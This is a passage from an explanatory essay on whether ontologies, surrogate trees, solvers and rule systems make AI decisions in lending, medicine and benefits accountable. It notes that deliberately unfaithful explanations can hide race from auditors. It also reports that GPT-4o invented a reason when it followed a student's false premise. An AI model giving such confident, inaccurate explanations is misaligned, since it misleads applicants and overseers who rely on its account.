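These improvements are substantial, but the volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of them had a PhD. The study also used only one pair of trees for each subject and size, so some of the difference could come from peculiarities of those trees rather than from the generality of their concepts.

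A more serious limitation for accountability is that the tasks tested how well people understood the tree rather than the network. In the third task, volunteers had to find an action that would change the decision "according to the decision tree". Where the tree and the network disagree, that action may not change the network's decision, so an applicant who understood the tree perfectly could act on it and be refused again.

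Using the ontology reduced average fidelity only slightly, from 92.7% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.2% to 88.2% for heart disease. In the 2019 paper, Confalonieri and colleagues consider the gain in understanding well worth this loss. They add that anyone unwilling to accept any loss of fidelity would have to keep the original network, which people can't understand.

However, a tree with high fidelity can still leave out an input that the network uses, as the one-question tree left out income. None of Trepan Reloaded's loan trees includes credit history. *ReasonX* (2026), a method for reasoning about decision trees, can also be applied to black boxes, but only if the tree imitates them with sufficiently high fidelity. Judging by the loan trees, this condition may be too weak for someone who wants to know which facts affected the decision.

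A lender could avoid the problem by letting the tree make the decisions. Confalonieri and colleagues report that their loan trees were 80.9% accurate, compared with 86.0% for the network and 80.5% for a more complex tree learned directly from the data. Accuracy would fall by about five percentage points, but the tree's explanations would be exactly right.

### An ontology built from experiments on the model

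The ontology in Trepan Reloaded describes lending or medicine and was written without reference to the network. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, instead build an ontology from the results of experiments on an image classifier. OCCAM needs only the classifier's scores, and it treats each photograph as follows:

1. A language model that can read images lists the concepts it sees, such as an eye, a beak and feathers.
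2. A second program marks the pixels that belong to each concept.
3. A third program removes one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The classifier scores the edited photograph, and OCCAM records how far its confidence in the original answer has fallen.

If $f_{\hat y}(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$ for photograph $x$, and $\tilde{x}_k$ is the photograph without concept $k$, the recorded effect is

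$$s_{x,k}=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(\tilde{x}_k).$$

The ontology links each result to the photograph, the concept and the class the classifier chose. A query can then average the effects of a concept over all photographs of a class, and a language model turns the averages into a written report.

In tests on 15,380 photographs with a standard classifier, ResNet50, removing a concept reduced the classifier's confidence by 47% on average. Removing the most influential concept in each photograph reduced it by 94%. The same approach can reveal when a classifier relies on questionable cues. When Russo and colleagues applied it to several classifiers that match images with text, all seemed to rely on people's hair to recognise volleyball.

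The recorded effects are evidence about the classifier, so there is much more reason to consider OCCAM's explanations faithful than a description based only on domain knowledge. OCCAM also keeps the edited photographs and their scores, so an auditor who doubted a result could submit the same edited photograph to the classifier again.

The written reports warrant more caution. According to one, the classifier recognises macaws mainly by broad categories such as "parrot", "tropical bird" and "plumage", and much less by the beak or the eye. This difference may reflect the size of what was removed more than how the classifier recognises macaws. Removing the parrot from a photograph removes the whole bird, which would lower the classifier's confidence however it recognises macaws, while removing the eye leaves the rest of the bird visible. Russo and colleagues adjust for size when they rank concepts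 for the image-text classifiers, and a similar adjustment would make the macaw report more convincing.

To test whether the ontology improved the reports, Russo and colleagues gave a language model the same experimental results as plain text, as a structured data file and as the ontology. The model wrote reports on five randomly chosen classes. Four other language models and 30 people recruited online then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each report was grounded in a set of images.

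| Judges | Plain text | Data file | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 235B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| People | 4.55 | 4.33 | 4.70 |

All five AI judges scored the ontology version higher than plain text, but people rated it only 0.15 points higher. Because each AI judge's average covers only five reports, a difference of 0.2 can come from one point on one report. Russo and colleagues describe the human ratings as a check on the AI judges, not a formal user study.

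The ratings also don't establish that the reports were faithful. A report that accurately described what macaws look like could seem well grounded in photographs of them even if the classifier used something else. The judges could have tested faithfulness as Mayne and colleagues did, by using each report to predict how the classifier would respond to new edited photographs.

Russo and colleagues also ran a reasoner over the ontology, but only to check its consistency, for instance that each experiment was linked to an image and a concept. This check can catch a badly filed result, but not a wrong interpretation of a correctly filed one.

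A lender could keep similar records. For the applicant with a low income and short tenure, it could record under "income" that her score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 if her income is no longer low. The explanation would then use the ontology's vocabulary but be based on a test of the lender's model.

### Replacing two findings with one term

Ontologies can also change an explanation's level of detail. Confalonieri and Guizzardi illustrate this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A method such as LIME first identifies the findings that contributed most to the prediction, in this case chest pain of the type "asymptomatic" and an "upsloping" peak segment. A doctor might want to see both, but a patient might prefer a simpler explanation. The ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of these two findings, so the patient's version gives high blood pressure instead.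 It also replaces the predicted risk of 89% with the word "high".

The replacement follows from the ontology's definition, not from anything observed in the model. A reasoner could give a supporting axiom set for it, made up of the definition and the patient's two findings. This would prove that the patient has high blood pressure as the ontology defines it, but not that the model responded to high blood pressure.

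The patient will understand "high blood pressure" in its ordinary sense. Doctors diagnose it by measurement, and medical records often include the reading. A patient with a normal reading could therefore receive an explanation that contradicts her file. Another patient might take medicine to lower her blood pressure and expect the model's estimate to fall, but the estimate would change only if the medicine altered one of the model's inputs.

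Replacing numbers with words can mislead too. In this ontology, any risk from 0 to 50% counts as "low", so a patient at 49% would get the same word as one at 5%.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi defend such changes by arguing that useful explanations are selective and simplify. They compare this to teaching the structure of an atom as a miniature solar system. Leaving out detail is often reasonable, since a patient doesn't need every input, but "high blood pressure" adds a condition that the original explanation didn't mention.

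An explanation can mislead a loan applicant if its terms are broader than the model's criteria. Suppose an ontology defines anyone with a low income and short tenure as "financially insecure", and the lender's model refuses exactly these people. "Refused because of financial insecurity" then describes the model well. But if the definition also covers people with a low income and no savings, the applicant might respond to the same explanation by building up savings, which the model doesn't use. Someone with access to the model could expose the problem with a single query about a person with a low income, no savings and long tenure. She is financially insecure under the broader definition, but the model scores her at 0.3 and approves the loan.

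An ontology used only for wording is still open to the criticism of post-hoc explanations. It repeats any errors in the attribution or surrogate that it puts into words, and its definitions can add more. It does make one step easier to check, because an applicant who sees the definition of "financially insecure" can dispute whether it fits her. But winning that dispute would change only the wording of her letter, since the model never used the term. The term also does not justify the refusal unless a lending policy rules out loans to financially insecure people.

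### Whether easier reading makes a wrong account more convincing

The studies of Trepan Reloaded and OCCAM did not test whether clearer wording makes people believe unfaithful explanations. Trepan Reloaded's volunteers became more confident in their answers, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while using trees that were slightly less faithful to the network. Their answers about the trees were also more often correct, so the extra confidence was partly deserved, but it would be a problem if they became more confident about the network as well.

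Experiments with other explanations show how this could happen. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, both of which law students considered relevant. They then generated three explanations that agreed with the model in 97% to 99% of cases. They showed each of 41 law students either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

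| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two relevant facts | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with the two relevant facts but not race or gender | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences were very large. The misleading explanations could match the model so closely because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender.

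Trepan Reloaded's rule excludes every feature that the ontology lacks, so it could accidentally hide the kind of objectionable inputs that Lakkaraju and Bastani hid deliberately. If a lender's ontology had no concept for postcode, a tree built with it would never show that the model used postcodes, and readers would have no reason to suspect the omission.

By contrast, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found that a model's accuracy mattered more for trust than its explanations, and that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust. Even high-fidelity explanations could not make people trust a bad classifier. This is reassuring for people who can see how often a model is wrong. An applicant usually sees a single decision, so she has to judge the model mostly by what the lender tells her. An ontology also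 makes explanations sound sensible, which removes the warning that a nonsensical explanation would give her.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to seven kinds of charts, including SHAP and LIME charts. People's sense of understanding rose by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 on a five-point scale. The results suggest that trust rose because people felt they understood more, and those with less experience of such charts gained more. A refused applicant is likely to have little such experience. However, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which people's reported trust did not match how much they relied on a system, so higher ratings don't prove that people would act differently.

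Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured what people accepted. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for judging correctly. The published accuracy figures imply the following acceptance rates:

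| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. Their data support "persuasive" better than "not informative", because most of the extra acceptance was of right answers. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 53% to 58% could easily be due to chance. The two-sided explanations look more promising, since they increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

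Judging from these studies, easier wording would probably make an unfaithful explanation more convincing, at least to people who can't test it. The danger seems greatest when the wording hides an input that readers would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried one remedy by letting six of their law students ask for different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. A lender that uses an ontology could similarly let regulators ask about any of its model's inputs, including those for which the ontology has no concept.

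## Ontologies and other explicit models that make or check the decision

A lender could let an explicit model make the decision, instead of using an ontology only to word its explanations. If a reasoner refuses a loan by applying written rules to the applicant's file, nobody needs a separate method to find out why. The lender can keep the inference trace, which records the facts and rules the reasoner used.

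Suppose the lender replaces its black box with the rule "refuse anyone with both a low income and a short tenure". The refused applicant's trace would list that rule and the two facts about her. She could dispute either fact, and if she proved that she had held her job longer, the lender could run the reasoner again and approve the loan.

### Rules that a solver applies

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe a system of this kind from their company, Aethis. A language model translates laws or insurance terms into formal rules. The system then applies the rules to each case using a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together. Aethis is trying the system out in UK immigration cases, where solicitors still make the decisions.

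The company argues for the solver on the grounds that language models mishandle nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Simpson and colleagues then asked it each of the seven missed questions ten more times, and it was wrong all 70 times. A prompt warning about this problem reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

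By April, most of these failures had disappeared, though the model's name had not changed. GPT-5.4's score on questions about construction insurance also rose from 96.6% to 100%. Newer models may rarely make such mistakes, but unannounced changes are themselves a problem for accountability, because a regulator who reran a refused case a month later could get a different answer. A stored version of the rules gives the same answer every time.

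The solver matched the expected answer in all 225 test cases. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the design, because the test measured agreement with the formal rules. Better evidence comes from 949 cases in LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, where the system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading language models.

A lender that wants a genuine trace has to run a solver rather than ask a language model to reason like one. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with a solver on legal texts in formal logic. The models' conclusions still differed from the solver's, and the solver more often concluded that there was too little information to decide.

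### The Glassbox proposal

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes Glassbox, a design for decisions that depend on unstructured documents, such as applications for welfare benefits. Leonelli agrees with Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations, but argues that a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Glassbox therefore uses a language model to read the documents and a Bayesian network for the reasoning.

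A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows that show which variables depend directly on which others, and a table of probabilities for each variable. It calculates how probable a conclusion is instead of deriving what must be true, so it is not strictly an ontology. But people can write down and inspect either kind of model before using it to decide anyone's application, so much of the case for accountability is the same.

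Glassbox would work as follows:

1. Experts and officials settle the network's variables, arrows and probabilities in advance.
2. A language model reads the applicant's documents and proposes a value for each variable, such as "unemployed".
3. The network tests whether the proposed values fit together. If they don't, the language model gets a new query about the doubtful point.
4. Once the values are coherent, the network calculates the probability that the applicant is eligible.
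5. A second language-model step puts the result into words, and the agency keeps the full trace for audits and appeals.

In Leonelli's example, the language model finds strong evidence that an applicant is unemployed but also weak signs of a regular income. The network treats this combination as improbable, so the language model looks again at the evidence about income, such as bank statements, and concludes that there is none. The trace ends with these figures:

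| Condition | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | Clear | 0.91 |
| No regular income | Unclear, then resolved by the second query | 0.83 |
| Resident | Confirmed | 0.97 |
| Contribution record | 18 months confirmed | 0.88 |
| Eligible for the benefit | Calculated by the network | 0.87 |

Leonelli made up this example to illustrate the design and has not built the system, so the table is not evidence of how well the system would work. The table does show how an applicant could use such a trace. If the agency refused her because it had counted too few months of contributions, she could challenge that entry with her own records.

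The last figure in the table, 0.87, looks wrong. If the applicant has to meet all four conditions, her probability of being eligible can't be higher than her probability of meeting the least certain one, which is 0.83. If the conditions were independent, it would be 0.91 × 0.83 × 0.97 × 0.88, or about 0.64. A figure of 0.87 is possible only if the network lets some people qualify without meeting every condition. With the network's probability tables as well as the trace, she or her adviser could redo the calculation to find out, which they couldn't do with an attribution.

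Leonelli doesn't want the network to simply accept whatever the language model extracts. Instead, each extraction should count as "virtual evidence", which shifts a probability without fixing it:

$$\frac{P(\text{income}\mid e)}{P(\text{no income}\mid e)}=L\cdot\frac{P(\text{income})}{P(\text{no income})}$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, and $L$ is how many times more likely that evidence is if the applicant has a regular income than if she doesn't. Suppose 10% of unemployed applicants have a regular income, and the language model finds a payment for which $L$ is 4. The odds of a regular income rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a probability of about 31%. Accepting the extraction outright would make the probability 100%.

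This gives applicants some protection against misreadings, but it also makes the agency's view of one person depend on what is usual for others. The network could discount accurate documents from someone in unusual circumstances, even though benefit rules normally depend on that person's own income, not the incomes of similar people. A second query carries a similar risk, since a pointed question may lead the language model to the answer that fits the network. Leonelli considers it an open problem when to stop the queries and how to get $L$ from a language model at all, because the model's internal scores are not probabilities of facts about an applicant.

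Some evidence supports leaving the probabilities to the network. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models from various families and release years did not update probabilities accurately given new evidence, though they did much better with their reasoning modes switched on. *ANCHOR* (2026) combines a language model with explicit Bayesian inference and reports better-calibrated probabilities and a traceable record. But in *ANCHOR* the language model also designs the network, and the paper warns that any structure the model invents may carry over into the results. Leonelli would have people specify the network, which raises the question of who has the authority to do so.

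The network in the benefit example has only five variables, so it is an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends. The language model reads the documents, and an agency could avoid much of that work by asking applicants four questions on a form.

### LOM-action and what its score rewards

In *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026), Zhu, Liang and colleagues at Yonyou, a business-software company, describe LOM-action, a system they built and tested for making decisions within companies. It represents an organisation as a graph, in which points stand for departments or people and lines for the connections between them. When a request arrives, a language model edits a temporary copy of the graph to reflect the rules that apply, then derives the decision from that copy.

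In one illustration, the finance department requests approval for an expense of 42,000 yuan. A rule excludes three of the 17 points in the graph from approving expenses. The language model calls one software function to find those three points, another to delete them, and a third to find the shortest remaining route to the chief financial officer, which runs through the vice-president of operations. The system logs every call with its inputs and result, so an auditor can replay the sequence on the original graph.

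Zhu and colleagues trained the model on 2,200 examples of 11 tasks and tested it on 1,100 more. All the graphs were synthetic, with 20 to 30 points each. LOM-action answered 93.82% of the questions correctly, compared with about 80% for Doubao-1.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two general-purpose models not trained on these tasks. Zhu and colleagues emphasized a second measure more, "tool-chain F1", on which LOM-action scored 98.74% and the other models scored 24% and 36%.

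Tool-chain F1 compares a model's function calls with a prescribed sequence. If $P$ is the share of the model's calls that match the sequence and $R$ is the share of the sequence that the model reproduced, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A call matches only if it has the right name, inputs and position. A model that answers correctly without calling any functions scores zero.

| Task | Measure | LOM-action | Doubao-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
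|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple questions about the graph | Accuracy | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| | F1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Whether two points connect once a rule has excluded others | Accuracy | 100% | 66% | 64% |
| | F1 | 98.7% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| Assigning slots without conflicts | Accuracy | 46% | 8% | 0% |
| | F1 | 100% | 22% | 41% |

A model therefore scores higher for following the prescribed procedure, which LOM-action had been trained to do and the other models had not. This matters somewhat to an auditor, who can't replay an answer that has no logged steps. But a high score doesn't mean the decision is right. On the slot-assignment task, LOM-action made every call correctly and still got more than half the answers wrong, because the language model did the final calculation itself.

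The second task in the table is better evidence for the design. The two general-purpose models often searched the full graph, including points the rule had excluded, and were wrong about a third of the time. In a company, such an error could send an expense to someone with no power to approve it. Some of LOM-action's advantage may still come from its training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare it with a model given the same training without the graph-editing step.

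The overall F1 scores also don't match the scores for individual tasks. Zhu and colleagues define the overall score as the average over the 11 tasks, but the task scores they publish average 99.5% for LOM-action, 10.6% for Doubao-1.8 and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These averages would make LOM-action's lead larger, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the totals.

In the current version, each request states which conditions apply. The tests therefore didn't show whether the system could find the right rules in a company's ontology by itself. If it used the wrong rule, the log could still record the calculation accurately.

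### Checking a benefit notice against the law

An explicit model can also check decisions that people or other programs make. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a checker for CalFresh, California's food-benefit programme. Counties must send people a notice explaining the legal basis for a decision, and the checker tests whether that explanation is consistent with the regulations.

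OpenAI's language model o1 translated the regulations into formal rules, each with a citation, and translated the reasoning in each notice. The facts came from published records of appeal hearings. A solver then tested whether the rules, facts, reasoning and decision could all be true together. If they couldn't, it returned a small set of conflicting statements and the regulations behind them, much as a supporting axiom set shows which statements lead to a conclusion.

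One case concerned a man in San Diego County who lived alone. He earned $12 an hour for 14 hours a week, which the county converted to $728.11 a month, and his unemployment benefit came to $1,950.30 a month. His total income was $2,678.41, and the checker used a limit of $2,082.00. The relevant rule is

$$\text{income} > \text{limit for household size}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{not eligible}.$$

The county had ended his benefits because he was $596.41 over the limit, so the solver found no conflict. The researchers then changed the decision to "eligible" and left everything else the same. The solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation on gross income.

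The hearing record shows that the solver relied on inputs it did not check. The county had compared the man's income with a different limit, $1,354.00. The $2,082.00 limit is for households in a category with more generous rules. His income was over both, so the choice of limit did not affect his result. For someone with an income of $1,700, between the two limits, the result would depend on which limit was entered in the file. The man also testified that his unemployment benefit might end that month. Without it, his income would have been below both limits. Under the regulations, counties should count only income that they can reasonably anticipate, but the solver compares whatever numbers it receives.

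Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case twice, once with the original decision and once with the decision reversed. The checker distinguished the original from the reversed versions with an overall accuracy of 0.977, and all the errors concerned student status. It was less precise at identifying which regulation was at issue ("localisation"), with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. If the set it returned always included the right regulation, a score of 0.51 would mean that only about one in three of the regulations it named was correct.

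Reversing a decision produces an obvious contradiction, such as approving someone because their income is too high. Real notices are more likely to contain subtle errors, such as an outdated limit, a payment that shouldn't count as income or an exemption the county overlooked. The study doesn't test whether the checker finds these errors. The original notices came from contested decisions, so a harder test would be to have the checker identify the decisions that judges overturned.

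A decision can also be consistent with the rules without being justified by them. Suppose a county ended benefits for a household with an income of $500, saying its income was too high. The rule above applies only to incomes over the limit, so refusing this household doesn't contradict it. In the San Diego case, o1 translated the notice into another if-then statement, which an income of $500 doesn't contradict either. To catch the mistake, the checker would need to treat the notice's claim about income as a fact and compare it with the file, or have rules about who must be approved. Wrongful refusals like this are the most important errors to catch for applicants, but the San Diego test reversed the decision and so tested the checker on a wrongful approval.

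A checker also doesn't reveal what led to the decision. If a black box refused an applicant because of her postcode, and her notice correctly stated that her income was over the limit, the notice would pass. This may not matter much for CalFresh, where an income over the limit is enough for a refusal. It matters more for loans, where a rule might forbid lending to people whose debts exceed 45% of their income but leave the bank free to refuse anyone else. A checker could stop the bank from approving a forbidden loan, but would accept any refusal of a permitted one, including a refusal based on a postcode.

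### Extracting the facts

Even if the inference is completely transparent, the steps that extract the facts, encode the rules and narrate the result can remain opaque. Glassbox uses a language model to extract facts from documents. The CalFresh study also uses software for this and warns that extraction errors can affect the solver's results.

Suppose a decision depends on four facts, and the software extracts each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all four are correct is

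$$0.95^4\approx 0.81,$$

so at least one is wrong in about 19% of cases, however sound the inference. With ten facts, the figure is 40%. To keep it below 1% with four facts, the software would have to get each one right more than 99.7% of the time.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since one badly scanned document could cause several facts to be misread. If all the errors fell in the same files, only 5% of cases would contain any. Some errors are also harmless. Misreading the San Diego man's income as $2,687.41 would not have changed the result.

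Extraction from standard documents can be much more accurate than 95%. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) used software to extract from Korean companies' annual reports whether each company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise. Bae checked a sample of 183 reports by hand and found extraction errors in 2, or 1.1%. At that rate, at least one of four facts would be wrong in about 4% of cases. But this was the third version of the software. Bae wrote it after an audit, and it changed 219 of the earlier results.

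Applicants can help catch these errors if the agency sends them the extracted facts to confirm before it decides. A second program is less useful as a safeguard if it uses the same extracted facts, because it will accept the same mistakes.

### Encoding the rules

An extraction error usually affects one applicant, but an error in a rule affects everyone in the same position, and the trace will look equally orderly for all of them. For example, the CalFresh regulation requires students to meet at least one exemption to be eligible, but the published formal version is "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption", which leaves out eligibility. If a county lawfully refused a student without an exemption, the facts would contradict this rule, and the checker would wrongly fault the explanation. Anyone who reads the rule can spot the mistake, which is an advantage over a neural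 network, but this depends on someone reviewing the rules.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models encode the same ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for cases on which any two versions gave different answers. Among the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. For example, a system that sorts people by race for the police was illegal under four models' versions of Article 5 of the AI Act and legal under four others. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause.

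Other disagreements came from mistakes. For a rule on unfair contract terms, Kimi K2.5 required two conditions where either should have been enough. Comparing versions exposes such an error only if the versions don't all share it, and Vernie and Grabmair found a shared error in the same rule. The models were given only the provision, without the definitions, guidelines and case law that a lawyer would consult, so an agency that supplied this material might get better results. It could also have lawyers examine the cases on which the versions differ before using any version.

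People, as well as language models, can encode the same law differently. Bae cites research in which legally trained people encoded Australian copyright law and reached different results unless they had first agreed on key terms. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that, in an earlier attempt to translate US tax law into program code, a language model's output was a usable starting point but contained many errors and depended heavily on the prompt.

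Bae compared a hand-written version of the Korean rules on company size with the status that companies reported in 10,901 annual records. For 2015 to 2017, a version based on the main rules agreed with 83–86% of the records. Agreement rose to 89–90% when Bae added a temporary provision, which let companies keep their old status until March 2018, and a rule that companies could use a grace period only once. The temporary provision is not in the main text of the law, so a program that encoded only the main text would have given some companies the wrong status, while still producing a clear trace for each of them.

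One sentence of the temporary provision can be read in two ways, which give different answers for 189 of the records. The companies' reports match Bae's reading in 130 of these and the other in 59. Bae warns that researchers who test a program against their own reading of the law can overestimate how well it works. The reports are a more independent test, but they show how companies applied the law, which could differ from what a court would decide.

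### Narrating the result

A trace can be too long or technical for an applicant to follow, so someone has to explain it in plain language. If a language model does this, the explanation again comes from a separate procedure, and it can leave out or distort parts of the trace. But the trace records the true reasons for the decision, so anyone who has it can check the explanation against it.

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, compared two ways of prompting GPT-4o to explain the output of programs that plan university degrees and construction-style projects. When a user asks why the plan doesn't include some alternative, a solver finds a smallest set of constraints that rules it out, and GPT-4o explains these reasons in ordinary language. When GPT-4o received the reasons as a plain list, it mentioned on average only 64%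 of them for degree plans and 69% for projects. When the researchers also told it how the reasons were connected, the figures rose to 84% and 85%.

In one example, a student asks why the plan doesn't place a programming course in the fourth semester. The solver found eight reasons, including that other courses depend on it and that some of those later courses run only at certain times of year. The explanation based on the plain list covered three reasons and added that university rules "may restrict" when students can take certain subjects. A student who wanted to challenge the timetable would not have learned from it which rule to challenge. The researchers ran the tests in March 2025 with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so newer models may omit less.

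A language model can also invent a reason. The student could have taken the same course in the third semester without making the plan any worse, and the solver correctly found no obstacle. Without the solver's result, the language model followed the question's false premise and answered that taking the course then would violate the prerequisites of other courses. An applicant who asks "Why am I not eligible?" could get a similarly confident answer even if she is eligible.

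GPT-4o gave complete explanations even from a plain list when there were fewer than five reasons. Many refusals probably depend on only a few reasons, and an agency may not need a language model to explain these. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes fixed templates as an alternative, which turn each type of formal statement into a set sentence. Someone has to write the templates by hand, whereas a language model is more flexible but can introduce new errors. In the San Diego case, one template with spaces for the income, the limit and the regulation would have been enough, and would have told the man which of the two limits the county had used.

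## Whether an ontology's own explanations need explaining

An inference trace can show an applicant which rule led to her refusal, but she may still not know what the rule's terms mean or why the lender has the rule. Someone could add definitions and reasons to the ontology, and she could then ask the same questions about those. An ontology layer might therefore only move the need for an explanation from the black box to the rules.

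### What a rule's terms mean

In *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation*, Guizzardi and Guarino (2023) object to the assumption that producing a symbolic model of an AI system, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, is enough to explain the system. They imagine a large set of rules formally equivalent to a neural network. They argue that, even if people could read every rule, the set would count as an explanation only if symbolic models were self-explanatory, and that such models are not. The objection applies to the interpretable models that Rudin recommends as well as to ontologies.

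A reasoner uses only the form of the statements it is given. If a lender replaced the word "default" with "K17" throughout its ontology, the reasoner would reject exactly the same applicants. The logic determines what follows from "this applicant has a default", but not which events count as a default. One lender might count a payment that arrived a day late, while another might count only a debt that went to court, and their rules and traces could still be identical word for word.

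Guizzardi and Guarino's main example is a small diagram of the kind database designers draw. It shows that healthcare providers treat people and that some people have more serious medical conditions than others. A provider can treat many people and a person can have several providers, but the diagram does not show whether those providers work together on one treatment or provide separate treatments.

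The proposed remedy is ontological unpacking, which means working out what in the world would make each statement in a model true (its truthmakers). If Paul has a more serious condition than John, the truthmakers are the two men's conditions and how severe each one is, so Paul and John need not be connected to each other. If a hospital treats John, a treatment must connect them. The unpacked model therefore lists treatments as separate things, and its designer can specify that each one involves a single patient but possibly several providers.

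Unpacking can also reveal that one word has two meanings. "Patient" means someone under treatment now if a treatment is a current arrangement with commitments on both sides, but anyone who has ever had treatment if a treatment is a past event. A hospital rule that gave "patients" free parking would cover far more people under the second meaning.

Guizzardi and Guarino think that legal disputes very often depend on such questions. They mention the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, where the meaning of "occurrence" determined whether compensation would be 3.5 billion or 7 billion dollars.

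### Unpacking the unpacked model

An unpacked model is also a symbolic model, so by Guizzardi and Guarino's own argument it doesn't explain itself. The version of their medical model that treats treatments as past events shows why. It allows individual people as well as organisations to be healthcare providers. When software generated examples of situations that the model permits, one example had the same person as patient and provider in a single treatment. The designer might never have intended this, but no rule excluded it. One more rule would do so:

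$$\forall t\,\forall p:\ \text{patient}(p,t)\rightarrow\neg\,\text{provider}(p,t)$$

In words, nobody who is the patient in a treatment $t$ also provides it. The designer can't decide by logic alone whether to add this rule. A doctor who bandages her own hand does treat herself, and a hospital that wants to keep records of such cases has to leave the rule out. But a hospital that wants its software to block staff from prescribing for themselves needs it.

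Guizzardi and Guarino cite research showing that designers can hardly imagine all the situations that a non-trivial model allows. A lender's staff may therefore not know everything their ontology permits, even if they wrote it themselves. Generating examples of permitted situations is a practical safeguard, because a nurse or loan officer can recognise an absurd case without knowing formal logic.

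Guizzardi and Guarino also acknowledge that unpacking typically produces a larger and more detailed model, and that simplifying it for a particular reader is a separate task with the opposite aim. The larger model has its own technical terms, such as "relator", meaning something that connects two parties, as a treatment does. A reader could reasonably ask for an explanation of those terms too.

This is usually not a serious problem, because people tend to ask about one point for a particular reason and don't need every term in a rule unpacked. Guizzardi and Guarino illustrate this with the question of why a certain hospital treats John. If the questioner wants to know why it is this hospital and not another, the answer is that John has a treatment arrangement there. If she wants to know why he needs treatment, the answer is that he has diabetes. Similarly, an applicant who asks whether her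 late payment counts as a default needs only a definition that settles that question, not the rest of the ontology.

Guizzardi, in *Data semantics, explanation and interoperability*, says that symbolic models begin the work of explanation but do not complete it. On this view, it is always possible in principle to ask for a further explanation, but a dispute about meaning can stop once both sides agree on what evidence would settle it. A loan applicant may then accept that she defaulted under the lender's definition and still want to know why a default should rule her out.

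### Rules that MYCIN could recite but not justify

Researchers faced this second question with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules that programmers had written with specialists' help. One of the first was MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. Its designers wanted doctors to be able to question its reasoning, so a doctor could type "why" whenever the program asked for information.

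*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a session in which the program prompts a doctor to say whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types "why" three times. The program first replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, then that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids, and finally that steroids bear on which organisms are causing the infection. It then displays the rule it is trying to apply. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids and there is only circumstantial evidence, the rule gives E. coli a weight of 0.4 and two other bacteria weights of 0.2 and 0.1.

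Each "why" took the doctor a step closer to the program's final goal, but none led to the medical reason for the rule. The reason was that steroids impair the immune response, which makes the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body. MYCIN couldn't give this reason because nobody had entered it.

When Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that they left out the reasons behind them. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what all the words meant without understanding why the rule was correct. For a seven-year-old, the trace would show only the child's age, not that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can judge when to break the rule, for instance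 if a child has a deadly infection that no other drug would cure.

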